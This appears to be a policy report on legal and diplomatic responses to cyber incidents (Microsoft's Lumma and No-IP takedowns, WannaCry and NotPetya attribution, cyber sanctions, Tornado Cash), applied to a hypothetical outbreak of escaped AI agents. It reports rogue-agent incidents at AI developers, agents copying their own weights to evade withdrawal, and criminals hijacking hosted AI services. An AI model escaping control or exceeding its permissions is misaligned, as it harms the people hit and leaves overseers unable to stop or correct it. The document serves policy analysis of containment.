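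The papers became public on 21 May. By then Microsoft and its partners had taken down, suspended or blocked about 2,300 domains. Traffic from more than 1,300 domains would go to Microsoft's sinkholes. The US Justice Department had separately obtained warrants for five domains, and Europol and a Japanese cybercrime centre arranged the suspension of Lumma's servers and domains in their own regions.

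Microsoft announced that the Justice Department had seized Lumma's "central command structure", but the attempt to seize the central server failed, according to SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown*, citing BleepingComputer. Lumma's operators began rebuilding within weeks. Trend Micro's *Lumma Stealer Returns* found that the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dipped only slightly in May and was back to normal by July. The operators had moved some of their servers to Selectel, a Russian cloud company. Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* later described Lumma as "back at scale".

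Microsoft had expected this and hoped for a court monitor, someone the court appoints to quickly approve the seizure of new domains without a new lawsuit. A monitor oversaw its 2016 case against a Russian state-linked hacking group until March 2025. A monitor is a better model for an outbreak than a single order, because the addresses would keep changing.

Some of these suits have helped police reach people abroad. Microsoft links one 2025 case to arrests in Nigeria, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court imprisoned members of a group whose domains Microsoft had seized in 2024. But in both cases the suspects lived in countries willing to prosecute them.

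### Cutting off a hosted model

Microsoft has also used the courts against people who abused AI models. In December 2024 it sued ten unknown members of a group it calls Storm-2139. They had collected customers' login credentials exposed online, used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services would do. They resold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on.

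When the papers became public in January, members speculated about who the John Does were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. Others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February, Microsoft named four men in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), and said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and elsewhere. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

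Storm-2139 was a group of people selling access to hosted AI models, so the case is weak evidence about agents acting on their own. It does show why hosted models are easier to police. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so an agent that relies on one stops working when the provider refuses its requests. The provider can close a single account, cancel a stolen key (the code that identifies a paying customer), or withdraw the model from everyone. Withdrawal would also stop agents whose accounts the provider hadn't found, but it would cut off every hospital and business that uses the model.

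Closing accounts alone often fails because criminals open new ones. Cloudflare, whose network hides the location of customers' servers to protect them from attack, repeatedly suspended accounts that Lumma's operators used to hide their own servers. Another gang used shell companies and forged identity documents to open more than 580 Microsoft accounts, and sold the certificates that make software look trustworthy. Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the gang carried on. In May 2026 a court ordered the domain seller GoDaddy and an offshore hosting company, Cloudzy, to keep the gang from controlling its domain, according to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026). Models struggled with identity checks in the *RepliBench* tests, but this gang's case shows that people could get past the checks for an agent without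 much difficulty.

| Who acts | What it can do | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling access to a model | Close an account, cancel a key or withdraw the model | Stolen keys, and agents that carry their own weights |
| Cloud or hosting company | Shut down a rented machine and keep its disk as evidence | New accounts in false names, and hosts that ignore complaints |
| Domain registry | Block or redirect an address | Domains run from other countries, and agents that don't use domains |
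| Operating system maker | Release an update or a removal tool | Devices that never update, and agents that find another way in |

The worst case for companies is an agent that carries its own weights, because withdrawing the model does not affect the copies. Security companies could still help by recognising the weights file, which usually exceeds ten gigabytes for a model of 27 billion parameters, even when compressed. But someone could alter the file enough to defeat a simple match, and many cheap devices have no security software.

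A company that sued over such an agent would also have a weaker case once evidence pointed to an accident, because the US hacking law covers people who access computers knowingly or intentionally. Police relying on the cybercrime treaties would have the same problem.

### The No-IP outage

Microsoft's 2014 seizure of No-IP's domains shows what can go wrong when a judge hears only one side. No-IP lets people reach a home computer or other device by name even when its internet address changes. Criminals also used the service, and Microsoft counted more than 18,400 malicious names on it. On 26 June a court gave Microsoft temporary control of 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft was supposed to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through, according to Krebs on Security (2014).

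When Microsoft took over on 30 June, the filter failed. No-IP said that Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the traffic. By No-IP's count, nearly five million names stopped working, about 270 for each one that Microsoft had called malicious, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable (No-IP, 2014). The Register (2014) put the number of disabled systems at up to four million. The last users got back online after nearly a week (Lemos, 2014).

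No-IP had not known about the case and complained that Microsoft could have reported the abuse to No-IP's staff. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days and soon settled, acknowledging that No-IP's owner was not knowingly involved. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the end of the botnets but called Microsoft's legal theory dangerous. Microsoft's history of its cases still lists the seizure as a success and leaves out the outage.

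Keeping the case secret from the criminals made sense, but it also kept out the one company that could have warned the judge that the filter might fail. In an AI agent outbreak, the equivalent company might be a cloud provider whose servers run both the agents and a hospital's records. A judge could hear from that company in a sealed hearing without alerting whoever ran the agents. If nobody ran them, there would be little reason for secrecy.

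### Acting abroad on a company's authority

American companies can use US courts to act against some services run from abroad, because those courts have power over the registries that run .com and .org. In 2012 Microsoft sued over 3322.org, a service run from China with more than 70,000 subdomains that were spreading malware. The operator settled and worked with China's national computer emergency team to block those subdomains. In 16 days the blocking stopped 609 million connections from more than 7.6 million IP addresses.

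When domains and servers are outside the court's jurisdiction, the company has to persuade others to act. A court ruling in Atlanta could not force Selectel to drop Lumma's operators, for example. Against the Necurs botnet in 2020, Microsoft worked out more than six million domain names that the malware would try in future and coordinated a response across 35 countries, but the court order covered only the American part.

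Other governments may reasonably object to this arrangement even when it works. An American company picks the target, an American judge approves it, and information about infected computers in dozens of countries then goes to the company's servers. No foreign voter or official has agreed to any of this unless their country's police took part, as some did through Europol in the Lumma case.

Companies can also draw governments into accusations. Several of Microsoft's lawsuits target hacking groups that it ties to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. In its Lumma announcement, Microsoft pointed out that Shamel operated openly and urged countries to deal with safe havens. A company's statement doesn't count as blame under the earlier test, which covers only governments. But if a company sued a state-linked group over an outbreak, the company's home government would have to support the claim or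 explain why it did not, perhaps before its own investigators were ready. China's foreign ministry already treats some private firms' reports as political.

### When the company made the agents

In the Lumma case, Microsoft gained from stopping the criminals and from publicising it. A developer whose agents have escaped gains from stopping them, but usually not from disclosing how they got out. Its logs could help victims clean their systems, but could also help a plaintiff such as California prove that the testing was careless. OpenAI's late notice to Australia may have had an innocent explanation, but a company in that position has a reason to delay.

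Companies that investigate themselves can miss incidents even when they try to be thorough. Anthropic found its first three incidents by having an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

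Public disclosures tend to be late and incomplete. Manifold Security, an AI security firm, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harmful things that their operators hadn't intended. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. The cause was fully disclosed in only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in 12%, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Manifold has a commercial interest in the problem, and the 70 days include time before some companies noticed anything. Still, defenders in another country would need the model and the cause first, and companies most often leave those details out.

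Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI is balancing transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs", and that most of the incidents under review are not public. Both concerns are probably real. The simplest remedy is to give an outside investigator early access to the logs, so that victims don't have to depend on the developer's judgement about when it knows enough to disclose.

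### What developers tell each other

By late 2026 AI developers had some arrangements for sharing information but no common system for reporting escaped agents. OpenAI told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and said it was working on one. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have had an agreement since 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the agreement does not cover developers outside the group. In August 2026 more than 100 technology companies signed an open letter urging businesses and governments to defend themselves together against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026).

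On 4 August, an alliance of more than 120 organisations led by the chip company Nvidia announced the most developed proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations promptly, and study the causes together. No single vendor could control the findings, which would reduce conflicts of interest. The exchange could also publish tests and detection rules for everyone to use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

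Near misses may be the most useful incidents for companies to share, because others running similar agents could learn from failed attempts before one succeeds. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that when a model uses access it shouldn't have, there is often no flaw to patch, and that nobody publishes the attempts that fail.

SAFE also puts learning ahead of blame, which should make companies more willing to report early. Its backers announced it as a draft and asked the public to help write the rules. The draft provides for notifying affected organisations but otherwise leaves companies' legal duties unchanged. Because American law has no general disclosure requirement, a foreign government whose own networks had not yet been hit could learn of an outbreak well after the companies in the exchange did.

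## How did WannaCry and NotPetya turn into accusations between states?

In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya malware spread around the world within hours. Governments formally blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia, in each case more than seven months after the first infections. By then engineers had contained the malware, so nobody had to choose between stopping an outbreak and accusing another state. An outbreak of AI agents might last for months, so states could be accusing each other while still trying to stop it.

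### WannaCry, from May to December 2017

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, which locks files and demands payment to unlock them. It copied itself between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. People soon stopped paying because payment didn't unlock their files.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The British government later gave figures of 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

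WannaCry badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target. The attack locked 34 of its 236 hospital trusts out of devices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but were still disrupted, in some cases because they shut down their own systems before central advice arrived. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Its technology agency had told hospitals in March and April to install the patch, but could not make them do so.

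A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the damage from spreading that evening. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Hutchins registered the address, which turned it into a "kill switch" but did not remove WannaCry from infected machines. By mid-September the NHS had found another 92 organisations whose systems were still contacting the address, though some may have been doing so as a security check. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said at a White House (2017) briefing that the Americans had been lucky and would not be so lucky next time.

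Governments and companies shared information all day without knowing who was responsible. At the same briefing Jeanette Manfra, a senior Department of Homeland Security official, said the first warnings came from partners in the Asia-Pacific region and later ones from Europe. She credited foreign partners with giving the United States time to prepare. By mid-afternoon she was in contact with all the major American internet providers. By nine that night more than 30 companies had joined the department's calls, and the department had published a technical alert for defenders.

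Private firms also led the first response in Britain, working with the new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They exchanged information informally but effectively, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). Inside the NHS, however, nobody had rehearsed for a national cyber attack, it was unclear who was in charge, and staff whose email was down used WhatsApp.

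The political response was much slower. On 15 May a Google researcher, Neel Mehta, pointed out that an early version of WannaCry shared code with tools of the Lazarus Group, which investigators had already linked to North Korea. In June the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attributed the attack to North Korea, and British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October, according to The Hill's *WH*. The United States formally accused North Korea on 18 December, 220 days after the outbreak, in a newspaper article by Bossert.

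Bossert said the next day that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined in denouncing North Korea. They did not all make quite the same claim:

- Bossert said that the North Korean government had directed the attack.
- Britain's statement called it "highly likely" that North Korean actors known as the Lazarus Group were behind it, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017).
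- The Australian Government (2017) said that its own intelligence advice and talks with allies confirmed that North Korea had carried it out.

The accusation came from the United States and its allies. Russia and China were also badly hit, as Bossert acknowledged, but neither joined it.

On 21 December North Korea's foreign ministry called the accusation absurd and a "grave political provocation", and the country vowed to retaliate, according to DW's *North Korea denies US cyberattack accusation* (2017).

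### NotPetya, from June 2017 to February 2018

NotPetya appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, inside an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Within a company's network, it spread through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and by using stolen passwords, so it could reach computers that had the patch. It demanded about $300 in bitcoin but had no working system for collecting payment, which suggested that its makers wanted to destroy data. IBTimes UK reported that it spread to 64 other countries. The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

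In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, power, airports and metro services. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of computers and servers. Several American hospitals couldn't create electronic records for more than a week, according to a 2018 briefing transcript kept by The American Presidency Project.

Ukraine's security service soon blamed Russia for NotPetya. Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too, as Fortune (2018) reported. That was a weak defence, because malware that spreads by itself can infect computers in the country that released it. Britain later blamed NotPetya's indiscriminate design for the harm to Russian businesses. In an AI agent outbreak, infections in the accused country would be equally weak evidence of its innocence.

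On 15 February 2018, 233 days after the NotPetya attack, Britain accused the Russian military of being responsible. The White House did the same a few hours later, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Denmark joined them. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* shows how the British government got from the technical evidence to the accusation. The NCSC assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, its highest level of confidence. Ministers then considered that assessment and "the broader context" and judged that the Kremlin was responsible.

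The Russian embassy in London said there was no evidence and called the statement part of a campaign to stigmatise Russia, according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). It added that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov had proposed on 22 December that the two countries' cyber security experts hold talks, and had received no reply. The embassy argued that a government with real evidence would have accepted. But a government with good evidence also had a reason to refuse, because the talks could have shown Russia how Britain had traced the attack to it.

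| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| First infections | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Formal US accusation | 18 December 2017 | 15 February 2018 |
| Governments accusing | US, UK, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan | UK, US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Denmark, and Ukraine earlier |
| Cost to one victim | £92 million (the NHS) | Up to $300 million (Maersk) |
| Estimated total cost | About $8 billion | $900 million to several billion dollars |

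The damage totals are rough. Wilkinson and colleagues take the WannaCry figure from an academic study. For NotPetya, The Moscow Times (2018) put the damage at $900 million on the day the White House put it in the billions. DW attributed losses of hundreds of millions of dollars at FedEx to WannaCry, but FedEx had reported a loss of that size from NotPetya. An accusing government has no reason to choose the lowest estimate, and few people can check the one it chooses.

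### Blame for the leaked American exploit

Both programs used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that the NSA had built for its own operations. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and argued that intelligence agencies should disclose such flaws, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack*. Smith had an interest in the argument, since the flaw was in his company's product. Vladimir Putin also criticised the United States.

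A reporter asked Bossert in December how much the NSA was to blame. He answered "Not at all", arguing that North Korea had turned the flaw into a weapon and used it recklessly. He said the US government told companies about almost 90% of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security. When another reporter asked whether the government had kept this one, he replied that the flaw predated the Trump administration and that the attackers had assembled their tool from several sources.

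Microsoft supported the accusation against North Korea despite the argument over the exploit, and the United States faced no penalty over it. But any accused government could easily cite that argument in reply. A country whose company published the AI model behind an outbreak might face the same criticism, though its government would not have built the model or had it stolen.

### How investigators build a case

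Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) divides the work of finding the culprit into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators study the code, the servers and the way in to learn how the intrusion happened. At the operational level, they try to establish what the attacker was doing, and compare the intrusion with earlier ones and with what each suspect could do. At the strategic level, they use political context and secret intelligence to judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution is a matter of degree, and that its quality depends on the time and skill available, the attacker's mistakes, and how much a government thinks is at stake.

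The WannaCry case follows this pattern. Bossert said that analysts had found links to tools, working habits and infrastructure that they already associated with North Korea. The way the attackers combined parts from different sources also helped identify them. This evidence could not show who had ordered the attack, as Bossert agreed when a reporter asked. For that, the White House relied on intelligence it would not publish. The Hill reported that it pointed to an order from Kim Jong Un.

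Attackers can also plant false clues, so a government that assigns blame quickly may accuse the wrong country. Malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018 contained traces that pointed to the Lazarus Group, which is linked to North Korea. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky showed that one of the most convincing traces was a forgery, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

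Some of these methods would work badly on rogue agents. Investigators recognise a group partly because its programmers reuse code and habits, but copies of the same open-weight model would behave much the same way whoever released them. Bossert said the hard part of attribution is working out who is at the keyboard and on whose behalf. If an agent has escaped, nobody is at the keyboard, and analysts who keep looking for a sponsor might wrongly identify one.

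### Why governments publish or stay silent

A government that is confident it knows who carried out a cyber attack may still not say so publicly. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, set out four groups of considerations that can weigh for or against going public: the intelligence behind the finding, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation, and what the government can do after making the accusation.

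Even good intelligence can be a reason not to publish an accusation, because the accused may work out where it came from and close off the source. Bossert also worried about being wrong, which he thought would have hurt American reputation and security more than speed would have helped. The severity of both attacks favoured publishing, since hospitals and ports had visibly stopped working and silence would have looked like weakness or ignorance.

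Washington was already putting so much pressure on North Korea that accusing it over WannaCry could hardly damage relations further. According to Axios, the same White House had been reluctant to criticise Russia under any circumstances, yet it accused the Russian military over NotPetya within hours of Britain doing so. Britain going first probably made this easier, though the severity of NotPetya may have been reason enough.

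In the WannaCry case, Bossert admitted that the American government had little room left to apply pressure on North Korea. He hoped the accusation would encourage companies to act and persuade other countries to stop North Korean hackers from working in their territory. Microsoft and Facebook had disabled some of the hackers' tools and accounts the week before. After NotPetya, the White House promised "international consequences", and sanctions followed the next month.

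Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should publish more detail than they usually like to. They say detail makes an accusation more credible, lets outside experts correct it, and helps defenders. Their argument seems right for technical evidence, which security firms often already have. It is less persuasive for an intercepted order, because publishing it might prevent the government from intercepting the next one.

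### Objections and counter-accusations

Russia and China argue that Western accusations are political and lack proof. When the United States, Britain, the EU and others blamed China in July 2021 for a mass hack of Microsoft Exchange email servers, Beijing said Washington had made up the charge for political purposes. Both governments can also cite a 2015 report by a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, which said states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts in cyberspace.

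The objection is partly fair, because choosing when to accuse somebody, and with which allies, is political. Britain's NotPetya statement says openly that context played a part. But a government can have political reasons for publishing a true finding, and Russia's embassy did not suggest that anyone else had released NotPetya.

China has increasingly replied with accusations of its own:

- In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research.
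- In 2024 the same centre claimed that American agencies had invented the story of Volt Typhoon, a group that Washington accuses of hiding in American infrastructure on China's behalf.
- In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people they described as NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games.
- In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

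China's foreign ministry was still calling Western claims political when it dismissed CrowdStrike's report in October 2026. China's own accusations have become more like American ones, naming agencies and individuals and giving some technical detail. Outsiders have as much trouble checking who gave the orders in these cases as they do with Western claims. The NSA does spy abroad, so it would be unwise to dismiss all of the Chinese claims just because they suit Beijing.

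Western governments reply that they have no duty to publish secret evidence. In May 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that states have no legal obligation to disclose the information behind an attribution. These governments also increasingly publish technical advisories with allies, listing the attackers' methods and signs of infection. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued one on Volt Typhoon in May 2023. A Chinese or Indian network engineer can use such a list without accepting the attribution.

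### Delay, allies and secret evidence in an agent outbreak

The delay in assigning blame for WannaCry helped cooperation in 2017. Asian and European partners could warn Washington on the first day without supporting an accusation, because nobody had made one yet. But governments could wait mainly because the registration of a single domain had stopped most of the damage. If AI agents were still spreading after seven months, the time Washington took to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry, ministers would be under pressure to name a culprit while their engineers still needed that country's help. Leaks would shorten the wait further. A newspaper reported the NSA's finding on WannaCry about a month after the attack.

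Wilkinson and colleagues think the WannaCry response worked because the crisis was small enough for experts to handle informally, without top-level political negotiation. They contrast it with COVID-19, when arguments about the disease's origin and mutual blame prevented governments from agreeing even on the threat. A large agent outbreak of unknown origin looks more like COVID-19 in this respect. But their evidence on WannaCry is mostly British, and they accept that WannaCry led to little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

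An accusing coalition is easiest to build among governments that already share intelligence. It can make a charge more believable to the public at home and spread the risk of retaliation. It does less for containment, because the infected machines may be in countries outside the coalition. Neither Russia nor China joined the accusations of 2017 and 2018, though both had suffered from WannaCry. In an outbreak, a technical finding joined by one country outside the alliance would be worth more than several extra allied signatures, even if it covered only how the agents spread and where the earliest known copy ran. Lavrov's offer of expert talks may not have been sincere, but accepting a similar offer during an outbreak would be a low-risk way to find out, provided the experts discussed only evidence that both sides could safely share.

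Governments need secret evidence much less to contain an incident than to assign blame for it. The United States published a technical alert on the first night of WannaCry, which was all defenders needed, but it has never published the intelligence about Kim's order. When an AI agent escapes, there may be no order to intercept, and the decisive evidence may be a developer's logs, which a government could publish without exposing a spy.

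## What do cyber sanctions add to an accusation?

Sanctions give an accusation legal force. Once a government lists a person or organisation, everyone under its law must freeze the listed party's assets and stop doing business with it. This can hurt people who run malicious software and companies that rent servers to them. It has much less effect when nobody owns the software, as American officials found when they listed the service Tornado Cash.

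### Four sets of rules

| | Legal basis | Who decides | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Emergency powers law of 1977, executive order of 2015 | The Treasury | Foreigners responsible for serious cyber attacks, and their helpers |
| EU | Council decision and regulation of 2019 | All 27 governments, unanimously | Anyone involved in an attack from outside the EU with significant effects |
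| UK | Sanctions law of 2018, cyber regulations of 2020 | A minister | Anyone the minister has reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement |
| Australia | Sanctions law of 2011, extended to cyber incidents in 2021 | The foreign minister | Anyone who caused, assisted or was complicit in a significant incident |

The American sanctions regime requires the least agreement. Under the 1977 law, the president may freeze property in which foreigners have an interest after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Obama used this power against cyber attacks in Executive Order 13694, which President Trump limited to foreigners in June 2025. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list of sanctioned parties. Courts uphold its decisions unless they are arbitrary or lack substantial evidence, according to the appeals court opinion on Tornado Cash, *Van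 Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024).

According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the EU can put people on its cyber sanctions list for carrying out or attempting attacks, supporting them with money, technology or materials, or being involved in other ways. Every member government must agree, so a single government can block a listing to protect the accused. The governments must give reasons, and the EU's courts can strike out a listing if the evidence is too weak. The list expires unless the governments renew it, as they did in May 2026 for another year.

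British and Australian ministers can impose cyber sanctions without a vote. Australia first used this power in January 2024, against Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian whom it blamed for stealing customer data from the health insurer Medibank. Anyone who deals with his assets risks up to ten years in prison.

An EU listing brings a travel ban and an asset freeze, and nobody in the EU may give the listed party money, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020). An American listing reaches further in practice because so many payments and online services pass through American companies. According to Whittaker's *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions to silence* (2026), Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, lost the use of her credit card, Amazon account and email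 after Washington listed her in 2025.

### Charges and listings over WannaCry and NotPetya

The United States sanctioned Russian military intelligence in March 2018, citing NotPetya among other attacks. That September, it charged Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry. Prosecutors said he was a programmer for Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company, and the Treasury Department sanctioned him and the company the same day. Prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in October 2020 and added two more North Koreans to the Park case in February 2021.

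None of the nine is known to have appeared in an American court, but the charges made travel risky for them and gave the public more evidence than the original accusations had. The papers against Park contained more than 170 pages on email accounts, servers and reused code, so outsiders could check much of a case that the White House had asked them to take on trust.

The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020, more than three years after the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. The member states voted unanimously to list six people and three entities, according to *Si vis cyber pacem, para sanctiones*, a commentary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The EU listed Chosun Expo over WannaCry and a unit of Russian military intelligence over NotPetya. It accused the six people of involvement in two other operations.

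When EU governments set up the cyber sanctions regime in 2019, they wrote that listing someone does not amount to attributing an attack to a state. The EU could therefore sanction a Russian military unit for NotPetya without formally blaming Russia. Under the earlier test, the sanction still counted as blame, because the unit belonged to the Russian state.

By 2026 the EU had become less cautious. On 13 July it publicly held the 16th Centre of Russia's FSB responsible for spying on member states and sabotaging critical infrastructure. The same day it adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions, against nine people and four entities, and for the first time did so in parallel with Britain, according to EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). British officials blamed the same centre for an attempted attack on Poland's power grid that could have left 500,000 people without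 electricity in winter, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

The EU's cyber sanctions list is still short. In May 2026 it held 19 people and 7 entities, according to ThreatCluster's *Consilium.Europa.Eu EU Extends Cyber-Attack Sanctions Until May 2027*. The July regulation added eight people and four entities, according to the Maltese Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Cyber-Attacks Regime*, bringing the total to 27 people and 11 entities if the governments removed nobody. (The ninth person may have gone on a different list.) By comparison, on one day in November 2026 OFAC listed 45 people and companies linked to a single Cambodian scam business, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

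### Listing the hosts

Since 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia have also listed "bulletproof" hosts, companies that rent servers to criminals and help them evade the police. In February 2025 the three countries listed Zservers, a Russian host that the LockBit ransomware gang had used. In July OFAC listed the Aeza Group along with two affiliated companies and four of its leaders, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. In November the three countries together listed Media Land, another Russian host, which Willkie also names among the targets of July 2026.

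Governments can use sanctions to follow up a takedown. In May 2026, European police took down First VPN, a service that hid its criminal customers' locations. Europol said the service had come up in almost every investigation it had supported in recent years. Two months later, Washington and London sanctioned the company and its alleged administrator, according to CyberScoop (2026). After police seize a service's servers, sanctions make it harder for the owner to buy new ones from Western suppliers.

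### Do sanctions work?

There is little sign that cyber sanctions deter the states behind the attacks. North Korean hackers went on stealing after the sanctions of 2018, taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The United States sanctioned Iran's Mabna Institute in March 2018 for hacking universities, and in August 2026 it sanctioned more people connected to the institute (Muncaster, 2026, *US Sanctions Mabna Institute Hackers for Iranian Cyber-Attacks*). Sanctions may still have deterred some attacks, because attacks that never happened leave no record. Researchers also can't compare sanctioned states with similar unsanctioned ones, since governments sanction the worst offenders.

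There is better evidence that sanctions disrupt criminals. After OFAC listed the Russian gang Evil Corp in December 2019, American victims risked breaking the law by paying its ransoms, and some ransom negotiators refused to handle them. The gang renamed its ransomware several times and then began using LockBit's, which hid who was getting the money. The sanctions presumably inconvenienced the gang and cost it some income, but Europol was still linking new malware to it in June 2026.

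Hosts can evade sanctions in the same way. Aeza's leaders responded to their listing by moving infrastructure to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. OFAC listed Hypercore too that November, but the governments took longer to respond to the move than Aeza took to make it.

In 2026 the United States listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web and email host popular with left-wing activists, as a terrorist organisation. According to Whittaker, its Italian bank froze its account, saying that refusing would have put the bank's own survival at risk, and the host lost its .org address. It announced its closure on 6 September, after 25 years, and thousands of websites disappeared with it. No court had ruled on the matter. A listing can therefore destroy a host within days if the host depends on Western banks and registries, but a court or the local police could usually reach such a host anyway.

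Some supporters value sanctions mainly as a signal. Each listing shows which conduct governments consider unacceptable, and other governments can join in. Eight countries outside the EU, including Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina, aligned with its renewed cyber sanctions in 2026 (The Brussels Times, *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions*). The signal is weaker when sanctions are also used against judges and activists, as they were against Prost and Autistici/Inventati. Even Autistici/Inventati's bank, which complied with the listing, called it political. If Washington listed a foreign host during an agent outbreak, many people abroad would wonder whether the host had really ignored the agents or had just annoyed the administration.

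### Tornado Cash, the service with no off switch

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 units of the currency ether, to a pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. Transfers are public, but an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals if enough people use the pool at once.

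The pools run automatically on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the Ethereum network. The developers could change the pool contracts at first, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a procedure that more than 1,100 people joined. Since then, nobody has been able to alter the pools, remove them or block anyone from using them. Other parts of the system could still be changed, including a register of middlemen who pay users' transaction fees so that the fees don't reveal who is withdrawing.

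OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. It alleged that users had laundered more than $7 billion there since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers, according to WorldECR (2025). The sanctions covered the website and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which could not be changed. OFAC treated Tornado Cash as an organisation and the contracts as its property, but didn't claim that North Korea owned or ran the service.

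The pools kept operating after the sanctions. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the number and variety of users fell immediately and stayed lower, but net deposits into most of the pools later recovered to or above their earlier level. The sanctions seem to have deterred honest users most easily.

Six users sued. One had used the service to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for them. The 1977 law lets the president block property, and Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own. He concluded that the pools didn't qualify because nobody could keep others from using them. The Treasury argued that the pools were contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties and that the pools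 were tools for providing a service, not services themselves, because they involved no human effort. He rejected the lower court's comparison to a vending machine because a vending machine's owner can unplug it.

The ruling covered only the unchangeable contracts and left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list. It would probably not protect a service whose operators keep some control, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. Even so, the Treasury removed the entire listing on 21 March 2025, after a lower court had ordered a reversal in January (The Block, *Treasury Department lifts sanctions on Tornado Cash*, 2025). The developer Roman Semenov stayed on the list, but now only under the North Korea programme (OFAC, 2025). American prosecutors had indicted him and another developer, and Dutch police had arrested a third.

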